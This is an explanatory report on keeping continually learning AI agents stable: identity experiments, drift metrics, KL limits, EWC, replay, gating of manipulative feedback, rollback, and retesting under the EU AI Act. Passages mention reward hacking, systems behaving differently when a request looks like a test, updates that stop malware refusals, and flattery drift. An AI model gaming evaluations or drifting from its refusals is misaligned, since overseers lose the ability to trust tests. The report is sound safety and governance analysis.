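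The calculation also assumes that a monthly update does no more damage than one made every five hours, although it would probably contain far more new experience. If the damage depends on the amount of experience, one monthly update might keep only 24% of the links, the same share that survives 144 small updates, and both agents would be equally distant from the original after a month. However, the slow agent would have lost most of its links in one day, which breaks Parfit's chain of strong connectedness, while the fast agent's chain would be intact. On these assumptions, frequent updating preserves continuity better than infrequent updating.

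Finally, the calculation treats lost links as gone for good, but networks can relearn what they have lost. It also counts all links equally, even though people consider some traits more important than others.

### Which traits people treat as essential

In *The essential moral self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols asked which parts of the mind people consider most important to identity. In one experiment, 148 Americans each read one of five versions of a story about a man called Jim who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. They then rated the statement that the recipient is still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

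| What Jim loses | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience moved the average past the neutral point of 4.

In another experiment, 209 people rated how much someone would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits 51.8% and memories 39.2%. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4%, while losing memories of commuting to work scored 21.7%. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones had one of the highest scores, 69%, compared with 18.9% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that people's ideas of identity centre on the faculties that affect relationships, especially moral traits. FORRT's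 *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, as successful.

The direction of a moral change also seems to affect whether people think someone is still the same person. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) drew on the case of a railway worker whose friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848. Half of 140 participants read that a kind man had become cruel after such an accident, and the other half read that a cruel man had become kind. They rated him from 1 (he is the same person) to 7 (the original man no longer exists). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

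Tobia found a similar difference with one of Parfit's own examples. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals signs a document that will give his land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. The average rating was 3.63 for this story and 2.85 for the reverse, in which a man who opposed giving away the land later wants to do so. All four of Tobia's averages are on the "same person" side of the scale, so the direction of a change made people less sure that someone was the same person but did not usually convince them that he was a different one.

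Other researchers doubt that these experiments measure judgments of numerical identity. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argue that many of them fail to separate identity from similarity. When people say that Jim is "not the same person", they may mean only that he has changed a lot. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) replied that the simplest explanation of the findings is that people take moral goodness to define a person. *One but not the same* tested Starmans and Bloom's criticism in two preregistered studies, and the results supported it. When the questions used ordinary names and pronouns to track a person through the story, the studies found no evidence that moral change affected judgments of identity.

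This criticism weakens the argument about fast learning much less than it weakens theories of personal identity, because the argument's third premise depends only on similarity. If the results are read as judgments of similarity, they suggest that people would see a change in an assistant's honesty as larger than the loss of its notes on last month's meetings. They also suggest that people may underestimate changes they like, such as an assistant becoming more agreeable. Both are extrapolations, since the participants were judging humans. Someone who uses an assistant only for payroll might reasonably care more about its memory for tax rules than about its character.

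### Ways to define an AI agent's identity

When a human changes, it is usually clear which thing has changed, but "the agent" in an AI system could mean the weights, a single running conversation, the character the model presents, or the model together with its harness. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews several recent attempts to choose among these. In one of them, Douglas and colleagues found that how people describe an AI's identity to it can influence its behaviour and what it reports about itself. An agent's claim that it is still the same agent is therefore weak evidence, since a change in the prompt might change the claim.

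The paper proposes looking at a "functional self", which two systems can share while remaining two separate candidates for moral concern. This preserves the distinction between the two phones and the one phone, and makes the number of agents depend on which kind of sameness someone has in mind.

**Measuring stability.** Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define an agent's identity as the set of its attributes that stay within a chosen distance of their earlier values, at all the times under consideration. Someone must therefore first choose the attributes, the permitted distance and the period. An agent might keep its identity over a day and lose it over a year. They propose five measures:

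- Identifiability is the share of fresh starts in which the agent gives the expected description of itself, such as its name and role.
- Continuity is the share of questions about earlier parts of a session that it answers correctly.
- Consistency is how often it gives compatible answers to differently worded versions of a question.
- Persistence is how similar its descriptions of itself and its goals remain from one session to the next.
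- Recovery is how far it returns to its original state after someone has disturbed and then corrected it.

Continuity here means memory within a session, which is much narrower than Parfit's relation.

The persistence formula is a poor test for gradual change because it compares each session only with the next and divides the difference by the largest difference between any two sessions. If an agent's goals move the same distance in the same direction after each of 100 sessions, each move is a hundredth of the total change. The agent therefore scores 0.99 out of 1, although it may have abandoned its original goals. An agent that alternates between two almost identical descriptions scores close to 0, because every change is as large as the largest one. The definition of identity avoids both problems because it compares all times with one another and sets a fixed limit on the distance.

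Perrier and Bennett tried the measures in five experiments on agents built with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Identifiability was 0 in every experiment, which they attribute partly to a strict matching rule. Some attributes changed more than others. In one experiment, the agent's role had shifted considerably by the sixth turn, while its main directive stayed fairly stable. Low identity scores did not reliably go with poor planning. The experiments were short and did not involve training, so they test the measures more than any effect of learning.

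An agent can also answer questions about its identity correctly and still act out of character. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) describe an agent whose name is in its context at one step, its role at the next and its privacy rule at a third. The agent may answer correctly when asked about each separately, but if the three are never in the context together, the privacy rule may be missing when the agent decides what to do with a customer's file. They propose two scores. Weak persistence is the share of periods in which each part of the identity is active in at least one step, and strong persistence is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step.

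*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines an agent's identity by a written contract. It lists the agent's basic description, origins, mission, values in order of priority, working habits, and the rules for changing the contract. An authorised change creates a new version, and unauthorised requests for changes should have no effect.

Zhao and Zhao installed 16 invented contracts in agents running on three models. When asked directly, the agents named the earlier identity they descended from in all 48 combinations. When asked to describe themselves freely, including where they came from, they named it in only one. In a follow-up with eight contracts, the agents gave all three of the identifiers checked in seven cases when the request listed the required items, and in none when the request was open. The agents had the information but did not always use it, so a recall test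 alone would have overstated how reliably they used it.

A contract gives users something definite to check, but Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that an agent can score highly by following a bad contract. If the owner formally replaces "warn customers about risks" with "maximise sales", the agent may follow its new contract perfectly and still be useless to a customer who relied on the old one.

In a companion paper, *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), Zhao and Zhao treat an agent as an authorised line of descent. The agent consists of an identity record, a memory, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model is replaceable, like the computer it runs on. Any of the three components may change without making it a different agent, provided that the change is recorded and someone with authority has approved it.

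To move an agent, the operator stops the old copy and blocks it from acting, saves its state, checks the saved files, connects them to the new model or computer, and gives the new copy sole authority to continue. The last step is needed because two copies may have identical memories, so memory alone can't settle which one is authorised to carry on the agent's work.

### Two hard cases

The first hard case is a system that changes internally while its behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift when it happens in brains. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a lasting change in how a network represents a task, without a change in performance on it. Over days and weeks, individual neurons in an animal's brain gradually change what they respond to, even though the animal behaves as before.

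Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, produced the same effect in artificial networks. They trained a network on 18 tasks in turn, mixing in stored examples of the old ones. Its accuracy on almost every learned task stayed at 95% or higher, but the correlation between its early and late activity on the same old task fell to 0.59, where 1 would mean no change. In a separate image-recognition network, they added a penalty that held the old activity in place. Performance on the first task stayed as good as before, but the network became worse at learning new ones. A rule that an agent must keep the same internal activity to remain the same agent would therefore make learning harder without improving the behaviour that users see.

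However, accuracy on known tasks doesn't show how the network would behave on untested inputs. Internal drift can also matter when behaviour stays the same, because some people rely on the internals directly. For example, if a developer watches for a feature like the "toxic persona" that OpenAI found in GPT-4o, drift could make the monitor unreliable.

In the second hard case, the memories stay and the model changes, the reverse of the first. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which replaced both the model and the software that runs it. The agent's identity record, memory, code and the identifiers of its 22 past tasks did not change. They say this does not show that the agent behaved equivalently. A new model may differ in when it refuses a request or admits a mistake. If people care most about moral traits, that difference could matter more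 to them than the surviving memories.

The proposals give different verdicts on the two cases:

| What has to stay the same | Internals drift, tested behaviour holds | New model, old memories |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or internal activity | Different agent | Different agent |
| Most memories, intentions and traits | Same agent | Depends on how many traits the new model shares |
| Chosen attributes, or fidelity to a contract | Same agent, if the tests cover them | Unknown until someone tests it |
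| Authorised lineage | Same agent, if the updates were authorised | Same agent |

A lineage can determine which copy may act and whose records it inherits, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent after a move also needs behavioural tests. Zhao and Zhao suggest running the same contract tests before and after the move, though their own benchmark study did not do this.

### An objection from degree and purpose

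A sceptic could reply that these disagreements leave the third premise without content. Similarity has degrees, and people choose which attributes to compare and how much change to allow. Once someone has listed everything that changed in a system, calling it "a different agent" adds no further fact. Parfit held much the same view about people.

The objection is right about the label, but a threshold can depend on a purpose without being arbitrary. Suppose a clinic uses an assistant to book appointments. The manager doesn't mind how it words its messages but can't accept any disclosure of patients' records. Before an update, the manager writes down both conditions and prepares 1,000 test requests. If the updated assistant words 300 replies differently and discloses nothing, the clinic can keep using it as before. If only two replies change but both disclose a diagnosis, it can't. The second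 update changes far fewer replies but breaks a condition the manager set in advance. Regulators make a similar choice when they decide which changes to a product need a new approval.

The part of the premise that remains is a claim about evidence. When a system's goals or commitments change too much for a person's purposes, its earlier record no longer justifies relying on it. This holds whichever theory of identity is correct, even if the system is numerically the same agent throughout. It also doesn't excuse a company from keeping its promises. The nobleman's wife might refuse to release her husband from his youthful promise because she thinks the man who made it is gone, but a company that updates its assistant every five hours can't use the same reasoning to disown what the assistant agreed to last month.

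## Ways to learn fast while limiting change

A developer who wants an agent to learn quickly but keep its commitments can limit how much each update changes it, using a low learning rate, weight averaging or self-distillation. None of these methods limits how much the agent can change over many updates.

### Why a limit on each update is not enough

Suppose a developer rejects any update whose KL divergence from the previous version exceeds 0.0002. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, turns this into a limit on probabilities:

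change in the probability of any output ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

For a divergence of 0.0002, the right-hand side is √0.0001, or 0.01. If the agent refuses a certain request 50% of the time, one update cannot lower that rate below 49%.

By this inequality, a hundred updates could add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, a complete change. The true maximum is a little smaller, because the same KL divergence allows less movement when a probability is already close to 0% or 100%. A more precise calculation shows that a hundred updates that each pass the developer's check can take the refusal rate from 92% to 8%, and about 140 such updates can take it from 99% to 1%.

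The check is even weaker if the developer averages the KL divergence over many requests. Suppose an update leaves the replies to 9,999 test requests unchanged but lowers the refusal rate on one dangerous request from 97% to 12%. The divergence on that request is about 1.93, but the average over all 10,000 is 0.00019. Rare but important requests therefore need their own limit.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) considers the main danger in self-modifying agents to be a build-up of updates that each look reasonable but together produce behaviour nobody authorised.

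### Fixed and moving references

The developer can instead measure every new version against one fixed reference model, such as the version that evaluators tested. The maximum change then stays the same no matter how many updates there are.

| Limit on KL divergence | Measured from | Largest change after 1 update | Largest change after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Previous version | 1 percentage point | 84 points |
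| 0.0002 | Original version | 1 point | 1 point |
| 0.02 | Original version | 10 points | 10 points |

The last row suits fast learning best, because the agent can use its whole allowance in one update and still never end up more than 10 points from where it started.

In reinforcement learning, developers usually apply a penalty instead of a strict limit. Training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and the best balance between reward and penalty doubles the odds of one of them, to 2:1. With a fixed reference, that answer's probability rises from 50% to 67% and stays there. If the developer instead makes the current model the reference after each round, the odds double every round. After ten rounds they are 1,024:1, and the probability is 99.9%. In *Gradient Regularization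 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that the best model after n rounds is the one a fixed reference would give with β divided by n.

Developers move the reference anyway because a fixed one can hold back useful learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a long training run in which the penalty increasingly outweighed the reward, so the model learned less and less. Resetting the reference to a recent version of the model let it improve again, and one reset reversed a sharp fall in its coding scores. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses regular resets to let a model change gradually.

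Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on models that summarise online posts. A model with a billion weights beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. For one of the larger models, resets made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%). Weakening the fixed penalty did not give the same improvement, so resets must do more than loosen the limit. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets also lead training to flatter regions, where the reward is a more accurate guide to quality.

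*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the opposite problem. In some runs the reward rises steadily while the model moves further from the reference and does worse on separate tests, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the original reference if the aim is to preserve the original model's abilities, and strengthening the penalty or stopping sooner. A developer can also combine the two uses of a reference by training against a moving one while separately recording the model's distance from a fixed one.

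### Penalties on important weights

A KL penalty protects behaviour only on the inputs the developer uses to measure it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as an imitation of the brain, which seems to make the synapses behind a learned skill less changeable. The method has three steps:

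1. After training on the old task, save the value of every weight.
2. Estimate how important each weight is to the old task.
3. Train on the new task with a penalty for moving the important weights.

The third step minimises

total loss = loss on the new task + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (current value − saved value)²

The first term rewards learning the new task. The squared difference in the second term grows as a weight moves away from its saved value. F is the weight's importance, measured by how sharply the old task's loss curves upwards when the weight changes. If F is zero, the weight can move without penalty. The number λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues liken the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

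The linear model of catastrophic forgetting shows what F contributes. Its weights started at (1, 0), which gave the correct output of 1 on example a. It then had to learn an output of −1 on example b. Example a uses only the first weight, so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With λ = 1, training on b alone ends as follows.

| Penalty | Final weights | Output on a (should be 1) | Output on b (should be −1) |
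|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| Equal for both weights | (0.52, −0.64) | 0.52 | −0.2 |
| EWC | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

With the equal penalty, the model half forgets the old answer and only half learns the new one. EWC finds the weights that fit both, even though they are the furthest from the starting point. It succeeds completely here because the old answer depends on a single weight. In a real network, behaviour depends on combinations of weights, but EWC rates each weight's importance separately, so its protection is approximate.

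Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that learned a series of digit-recognition tasks. An equal penalty on changing every weight protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in turn with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games, scoring it up to 1 point per game for playing at human level or better. Its total stayed below 1 without EWC because it never retained the ability to play more than one game, but it learned to play several with EWC. The agent also had other help, including a separate short-term memory and a small number of reserved weights for each game.

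Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on digits in a paper with the same title. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, but found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. EWC also has to store each weight's old value and importance. In its original form, it requires detecting when one task ends and the next begins.

### Replaying old examples

Replay protects old behaviour by keeping a sample of earlier examples and mixing some into each new batch, so that training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on both old and new examples. In the linear model, alternating between a and b leads to the same weights that EWC finds, but replay doesn't require an estimate of which weights matter.

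The main drawback of replay is that the number of examples to store and replay rises in proportion to the number of tasks, which is why Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider it impractical for very many tasks. If an agent replays 100 examples of every earlier task while it learns from 1,000 new examples, the old examples equal the new ones after 10 tasks and outnumber them ten to one after 100. Replay can take up much of the training even with only one new subject, as it did when Kalra and colleagues taught OLMo-2 mathematics.

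A fixed budget for stored examples avoids the growth but can miss rare behaviour. If one in 10,000 old examples shows the model refusing a dangerous request, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such example. A developer who wants to preserve refusals has to add them to the store deliberately.

Even a good store of old examples doesn't protect the model at every moment. Harun and Kanan's image classifier replayed old pictures and still lost accuracy at the start of each session. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) add in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* that replay is poorly suited to gradual change, because there is then no clear line between old examples and new ones.

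### Pairing a fast learner with a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain learns at two speeds. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records new experiences and later replays them, especially during sleep. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns gradually from these replays, mixed with older memories. The brain can therefore use a new memory at once without overwriting what the neocortex has already learned.

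A slow learner filters out temporary changes but follows lasting ones, including a lasting push from users towards flattery. Suppose a system estimates delivery times, and a road closure makes ten deliveries an hour late. A fast estimate that moves halfway to each new observation rises by almost the full hour. A slow one that moves 1% of the way rises by less than 6 minutes, so it is still close to the normal time when the road reopens. If the closure lasts for 300 deliveries, however, the slow estimate rises by 57 minutes.

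Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, extend the idea from two speeds to many. In their Hope design, whose blocks of weights update at different intervals, a block that updates every 512 steps works as follows:

1. For 512 steps, its weights stay the same while the program adds up the gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate.
2. At the end, the program subtracts the total from the weights.
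3. Faster blocks update several times in the meantime. If they lose something, the slower block may still hold it, and training can pass it back to them.

Behrouz and colleagues adapted Llama 3 models to this design and trained them to sort text into categories that arrived a few at a time, such as 77 types of question from bank customers. The adapted models did better than ordinary models that used EWC. In another test, models studied two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, in turn. An ordinary model that held the lessons only in its context translated much worse than when it had studied each language alone. A version with three extra levels of memory almost closed that gap.

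The design uses more memory than an ordinary model. Models whose slowest block updated more often scored lower on questions about long texts, so part of the benefit comes from having a block that rarely changes. But the update rule sets no limit on total change. If the gradients all point the same way and the learning rates are equal, a block that updates every 512 steps moves as far in the long run as one that updates every step.

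Chua and colleagues applied several speeds to reinforcement learning. Their agents learn successor features, which are predictions of how much of each relevant feature an action will lead to. If a robot expects an action to bring 8 units of forward movement and 2 of stumbling, and values these at +1 and −3 each, the action is worth 8 − 6 = 2. The method keeps several copies of the weights that make these predictions, linked like Benna and Fusi's beakers:

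1. The fastest copy takes an ordinary training step.
2. The next copy pulls it part of the way back.
3. Each slower copy moves a little towards its neighbours on both sides, and the movements get smaller along the chain.

They tested this on simulated robots whose body mass kept changing and on an agent in rooms with a slippery floor. Methods that protect old learning, including EWC, did better than methods that restore plasticity by resetting parts of the network. The linked copies did better than EWC, and linked copies with successor features did best when the changes were large. Six or nine copies generally worked better than three. Continual backpropagation was one of the weaker methods, although it had largely prevented loss of plasticity in the experiments by Dohare and colleagues. Those experiments changed the task or the floor abruptly, whereas here conditions changed gradually and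 often returned to earlier ones, so old learning stayed useful.

The linked copies also performed better than proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. The two methods differ in other ways, but the result suggests that small updates alone don't make an agent stable enough. Each copy adds computing time, and the method works only with the simplest training rule. The more common Adam method rescales the updates, which disturbs the differences in speed.

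### Judging which changes to accept

Penalties, replay and slow learners resist change whether or not it is good, but users' feedback contains both honest corrections and attempts at manipulation. In *Selective Rigidity*, Chakraborty, Srivastava and Nandu study gates, which are programs that accept or reject each proposed change. They want a gate to reject changes that would alter an agent's declared identity and accept corrections that leave it intact. They score a gate by multiplying the share of harmful changes it rejects by the share of legitimate ones it accepts.

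Suppose that a gate cannot tell the two kinds apart. It then accepts both with the same probability, p, and resists harmful changes with probability 1 − p, so

score = p(1 − p)

The score is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. A gate that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a limit of about 1/4 for any gate that looks only at the agent's current output. The simple derivation gives the same number, but it holds only if harmful and legitimate changes produce outputs that look alike. If the outputs differ enough for a gate to accept legitimate changes 10 percentage points more often than harmful ones, the best possible score rises to about 0.30.

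Chakraborty and colleagues propose also looking at the path of an agent's behaviour over time. Their gate uses a model to predict how the agent will behave next, and flags the agent when the prediction is suddenly far off or when the total drift passes a threshold. The total drift check is another form of fixed reference, and it can detect a long series of small changes that would each pass on their own.

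The experiment is weak evidence that the gate works. Agents built on two sizes of Qwen2.5 went through 70 turns of social pressure, false claims of authority and planted memories. The gate scored 0.260 and a random gate scored 0.239. With 30 runs per method, the 95% confidence interval for the gate's score was 0.212 to 0.306, which includes 1/4. The gate was the only method that accepted more than 70% of legitimate corrections while resisting more than 15% of harmful changes. However, 15% is a low standard for a system that protects patients' records or refuses to write malware.

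### Repeating character training

Developers currently train a model's character, such as its honesty and its refusals, near the end of the process, so little training follows that could undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a system that learns in use loses this advantage. The paper suggests giving the model a small amount of character training every day before putting it back into use.

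Suppose that each day's learning moves a trait 1 unit away from its target, and each night's character training removes 10% of the total distance. The distance settles at 0.9 × 1 / 0.1, or 9 units, by the formula for the lag of a running estimate. Without the nightly training, it would reach 100 units after 100 days. Repeated training can therefore turn unlimited drift into a constant error, as long as it keeps pace with the learning that causes the drift. If the developer doubles the speed of learning without changing the character training, the error doubles to 18 units.

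Such training works only for the traits it covers, and it is itself an update that may erase some of what the agent learned that day. It is also unclear how much it would cost developers. Chan notes that many existing alignment methods assume a single unchanging base model and do not suit one that keeps changing.

### Restoring an earlier version

If prevention fails, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. If a fault appears somewhere in a series of 100 checkpoints and persists, the developer can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the first faulty version, and repeat. Seven tests are enough to find where the fault began. Gradual drift has no such point, so the developer must decide in advance how far from the fixed reference is too far.

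A rollback must cover everything that has changed. Tallam tested what happens when it doesn't, using an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini with a written description of its own character. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. On five difficult tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, another model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style:

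| Condition | Rating for decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| New description with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The share of the shift that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 68%. The agent's behaviour also matched its active description much less closely than before. The exact figure is unreliable because the experiment used only five tasks and a single model as judge, but the result shows how someone could inspect the restored file and wrongly conclude that the agent was back to normal.

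A safer procedure is to save the agent's weights, prompts, memory and tools together and restore them together. The developer can then retrain the agent on the useful experience lost in the restore. If that experience includes whatever caused the fault, such as ratings that reward flattery, the fault will probably return.

### When the original version was wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a strong anchor preserves a model's faults along with its strengths. Suppose a medical assistant answers a dosing question wrongly 90% of the time. If the KL divergence between its answers to that question and the original model's may never exceed 0.02, the error rate can fall by at most 10 points, to 80%, however much corrective feedback it receives. EWC can protect the weights that produce the error, and replay can keep training the model on its old mistake.

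*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a more general version of this trade-off. It studies models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for correct final answers. Such models can drift into wording that people find hard to read. The paper shows that for any limit on the drift from human language, a looser limit allows a higher reward. This is because the best-scoring model gives all its probability to the most likely correct answer, and every step towards that extreme takes it further from a reference that gives other answers some probability. The proof treats human language as a fixed set of probabilities, so it also applies to a fixed reference model.

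The proof does not show how large the loss is. Sullivan and Koller say that a small drift may be enough for a satisfactory score on some tasks. Still, limiting drift can reduce performance. When DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers penalised the model for mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, it became easier to read but performed worse.

The objection is strongest against protection that developers cannot remove. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* expresses hope for character training that would be much harder to override, even by fine-tuning the weights. That would help if someone stole the model or manipulated its training data, but it would also make a mistake in the original character harder to fix.

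A fixed reference is easier to correct because it restricts the automatic learning, not the developer. When the assistant reaches its limit, the developer can examine what has changed, fix the dose, and adopt the corrected version as the new reference. The limit can also be strict for refusals and loose for medical facts. The developer should still keep the first reference for comparison, because ten approved changes, each with a KL divergence of 0.02, can lower a refusal rate from about 92% to 8%. A hundred small automatic changes can do the same, but the approvals give a person ten chances to notice.

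## When an updated system has to be tested or approved again

A safety test covers only the version tested. Suppose an evaluation takes two weeks and the developer releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor has done at its fastest. About 67 newer versions will have shipped by the time the result arrives. The result may still hold for the current version, but the developer can't assume that it does, as it could with a frozen model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that the evaluation of a learning system has a "half-life", because every interaction could move the system further from what evaluators tested. An evaluation can also become outdated suddenly, because behaviour sometimes stays the same through many small changes and then shifts.

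### Testing a sample of versions or the update process

One option is to test only some versions. A team that runs two-week evaluations one at a time can test 26 of the 1,752 versions that a five-hour update cycle produces in a year. If a lasting fault appears just after the team picks a version, the team won't see it in a result for four weeks, because the next evaluation starts two weeks later and takes another two. Starting overlapping evaluations every day cuts the longest delay to 15 days. Temporary faults are easier to miss. If the team runs one evaluation at a time, a fault that lasts for ten versions, or about two days, has only a 15% chance of being in a version the team picks. A quick automatic test of every version would catch some of these faults, but only in behaviour that someone thought to test.

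Testers could instead examine the update process, including what data the system may learn from, how much one update may change it and who can stop a release. They could run the process on copies of the system, with simulated users who reward flattery or push back on refusals, and test the updated copies. Once approved, the process can produce any number of versions without further delay.

Rare failures add up under this approach. If one update in 1,000 introduces a serious fault that the process doesn't catch, a system with 1,752 updates a year has an 83% chance of at least one such fault. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trial updates with no such faults. Real users may also behave in ways that the simulation left out.

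### Retesting after a measured amount of change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed system to stay within a set distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would trigger a new evaluation. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares two ways to measure this distance.

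The method they prefer scores both versions on a few broad abilities and adds up the sizes of the differences to get a distance. If the scores change from 5, 5, 5 and 5 to 6, 5, 4 and 5, the distance is 2. Successive changes in the same direction accumulate, so the measure can detect gradual drift.

The alternative compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for chance agreement. Suppose each question has four options and both versions give the correct option an average probability of 80%. Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree about 65% of the time. If the two versions agree 90% of the time, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement.

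Ability scores can stay level while many individual answers change, and a comparison of answers depends heavily on the choice of questions. Neither method is designed to measure what a system tends to do with its abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system's propensities, and therefore its risks, may change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to future work. For example, if a coding assistant was already able to write malware and an update made it stop refusing to, its ability scores might stay the same.

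Frequent testing also gives a system more chances to adapt to the tests, for instance by acting more cautiously when a request looks like a test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. Mature tools for this don't exist yet, and the checks could raise false alarms, because a network's internal activity can drift while its behaviour stays the same.

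### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. The provider of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment before releasing it, to check that it meets requirements including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

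Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, a system changed in this way counts as a new one and should undergo a new assessment. That assessment need not repeat tests on parts of the system the change didn't affect, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

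Under *Article 43.4* of the AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. How much this exemption covers depends on how precisely the provider must describe future changes. It would cover very little if the provider had to list exact changes, but almost anything if "the system will adapt to feedback" were enough. CERRE reads the article as requiring changes to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, but notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the assessment's scope.

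Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that providers can set such limits reliably. They know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they don't expect one soon. Instead of predicting the change, a provider could test every new version and block any that falls outside the limits, but the tests would catch only changes in the behaviour they cover.

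CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with a retailer's system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because it looks routine but may change how accurate the system is for different demographic groups. The retailer could also change the system's risks by adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, without changing the code or the training data.

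Updating one system can also cause harm through another that nobody has modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first one's risk scores. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

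Article 15(4) of the Act also covers feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning, its provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This would apply to a hiring system that learns from recruiters' decisions after its own rankings have influenced those decisions. It is less clear whether flattery counts as a biased output, and a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

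These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidance on substantial modification, according to CERRE.

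### Who is responsible for a modified general-purpose model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under these guidelines, a provider could update its model every five hours for years without creating a new one. This resembles the philosophical view that an agent remains the same agent as long as its line of descent is authorised.

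The provider still has duties when an updated model counts as the same model. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the provider must continuously assess and reduce the model's risks. The Commission says the provider may do this by combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

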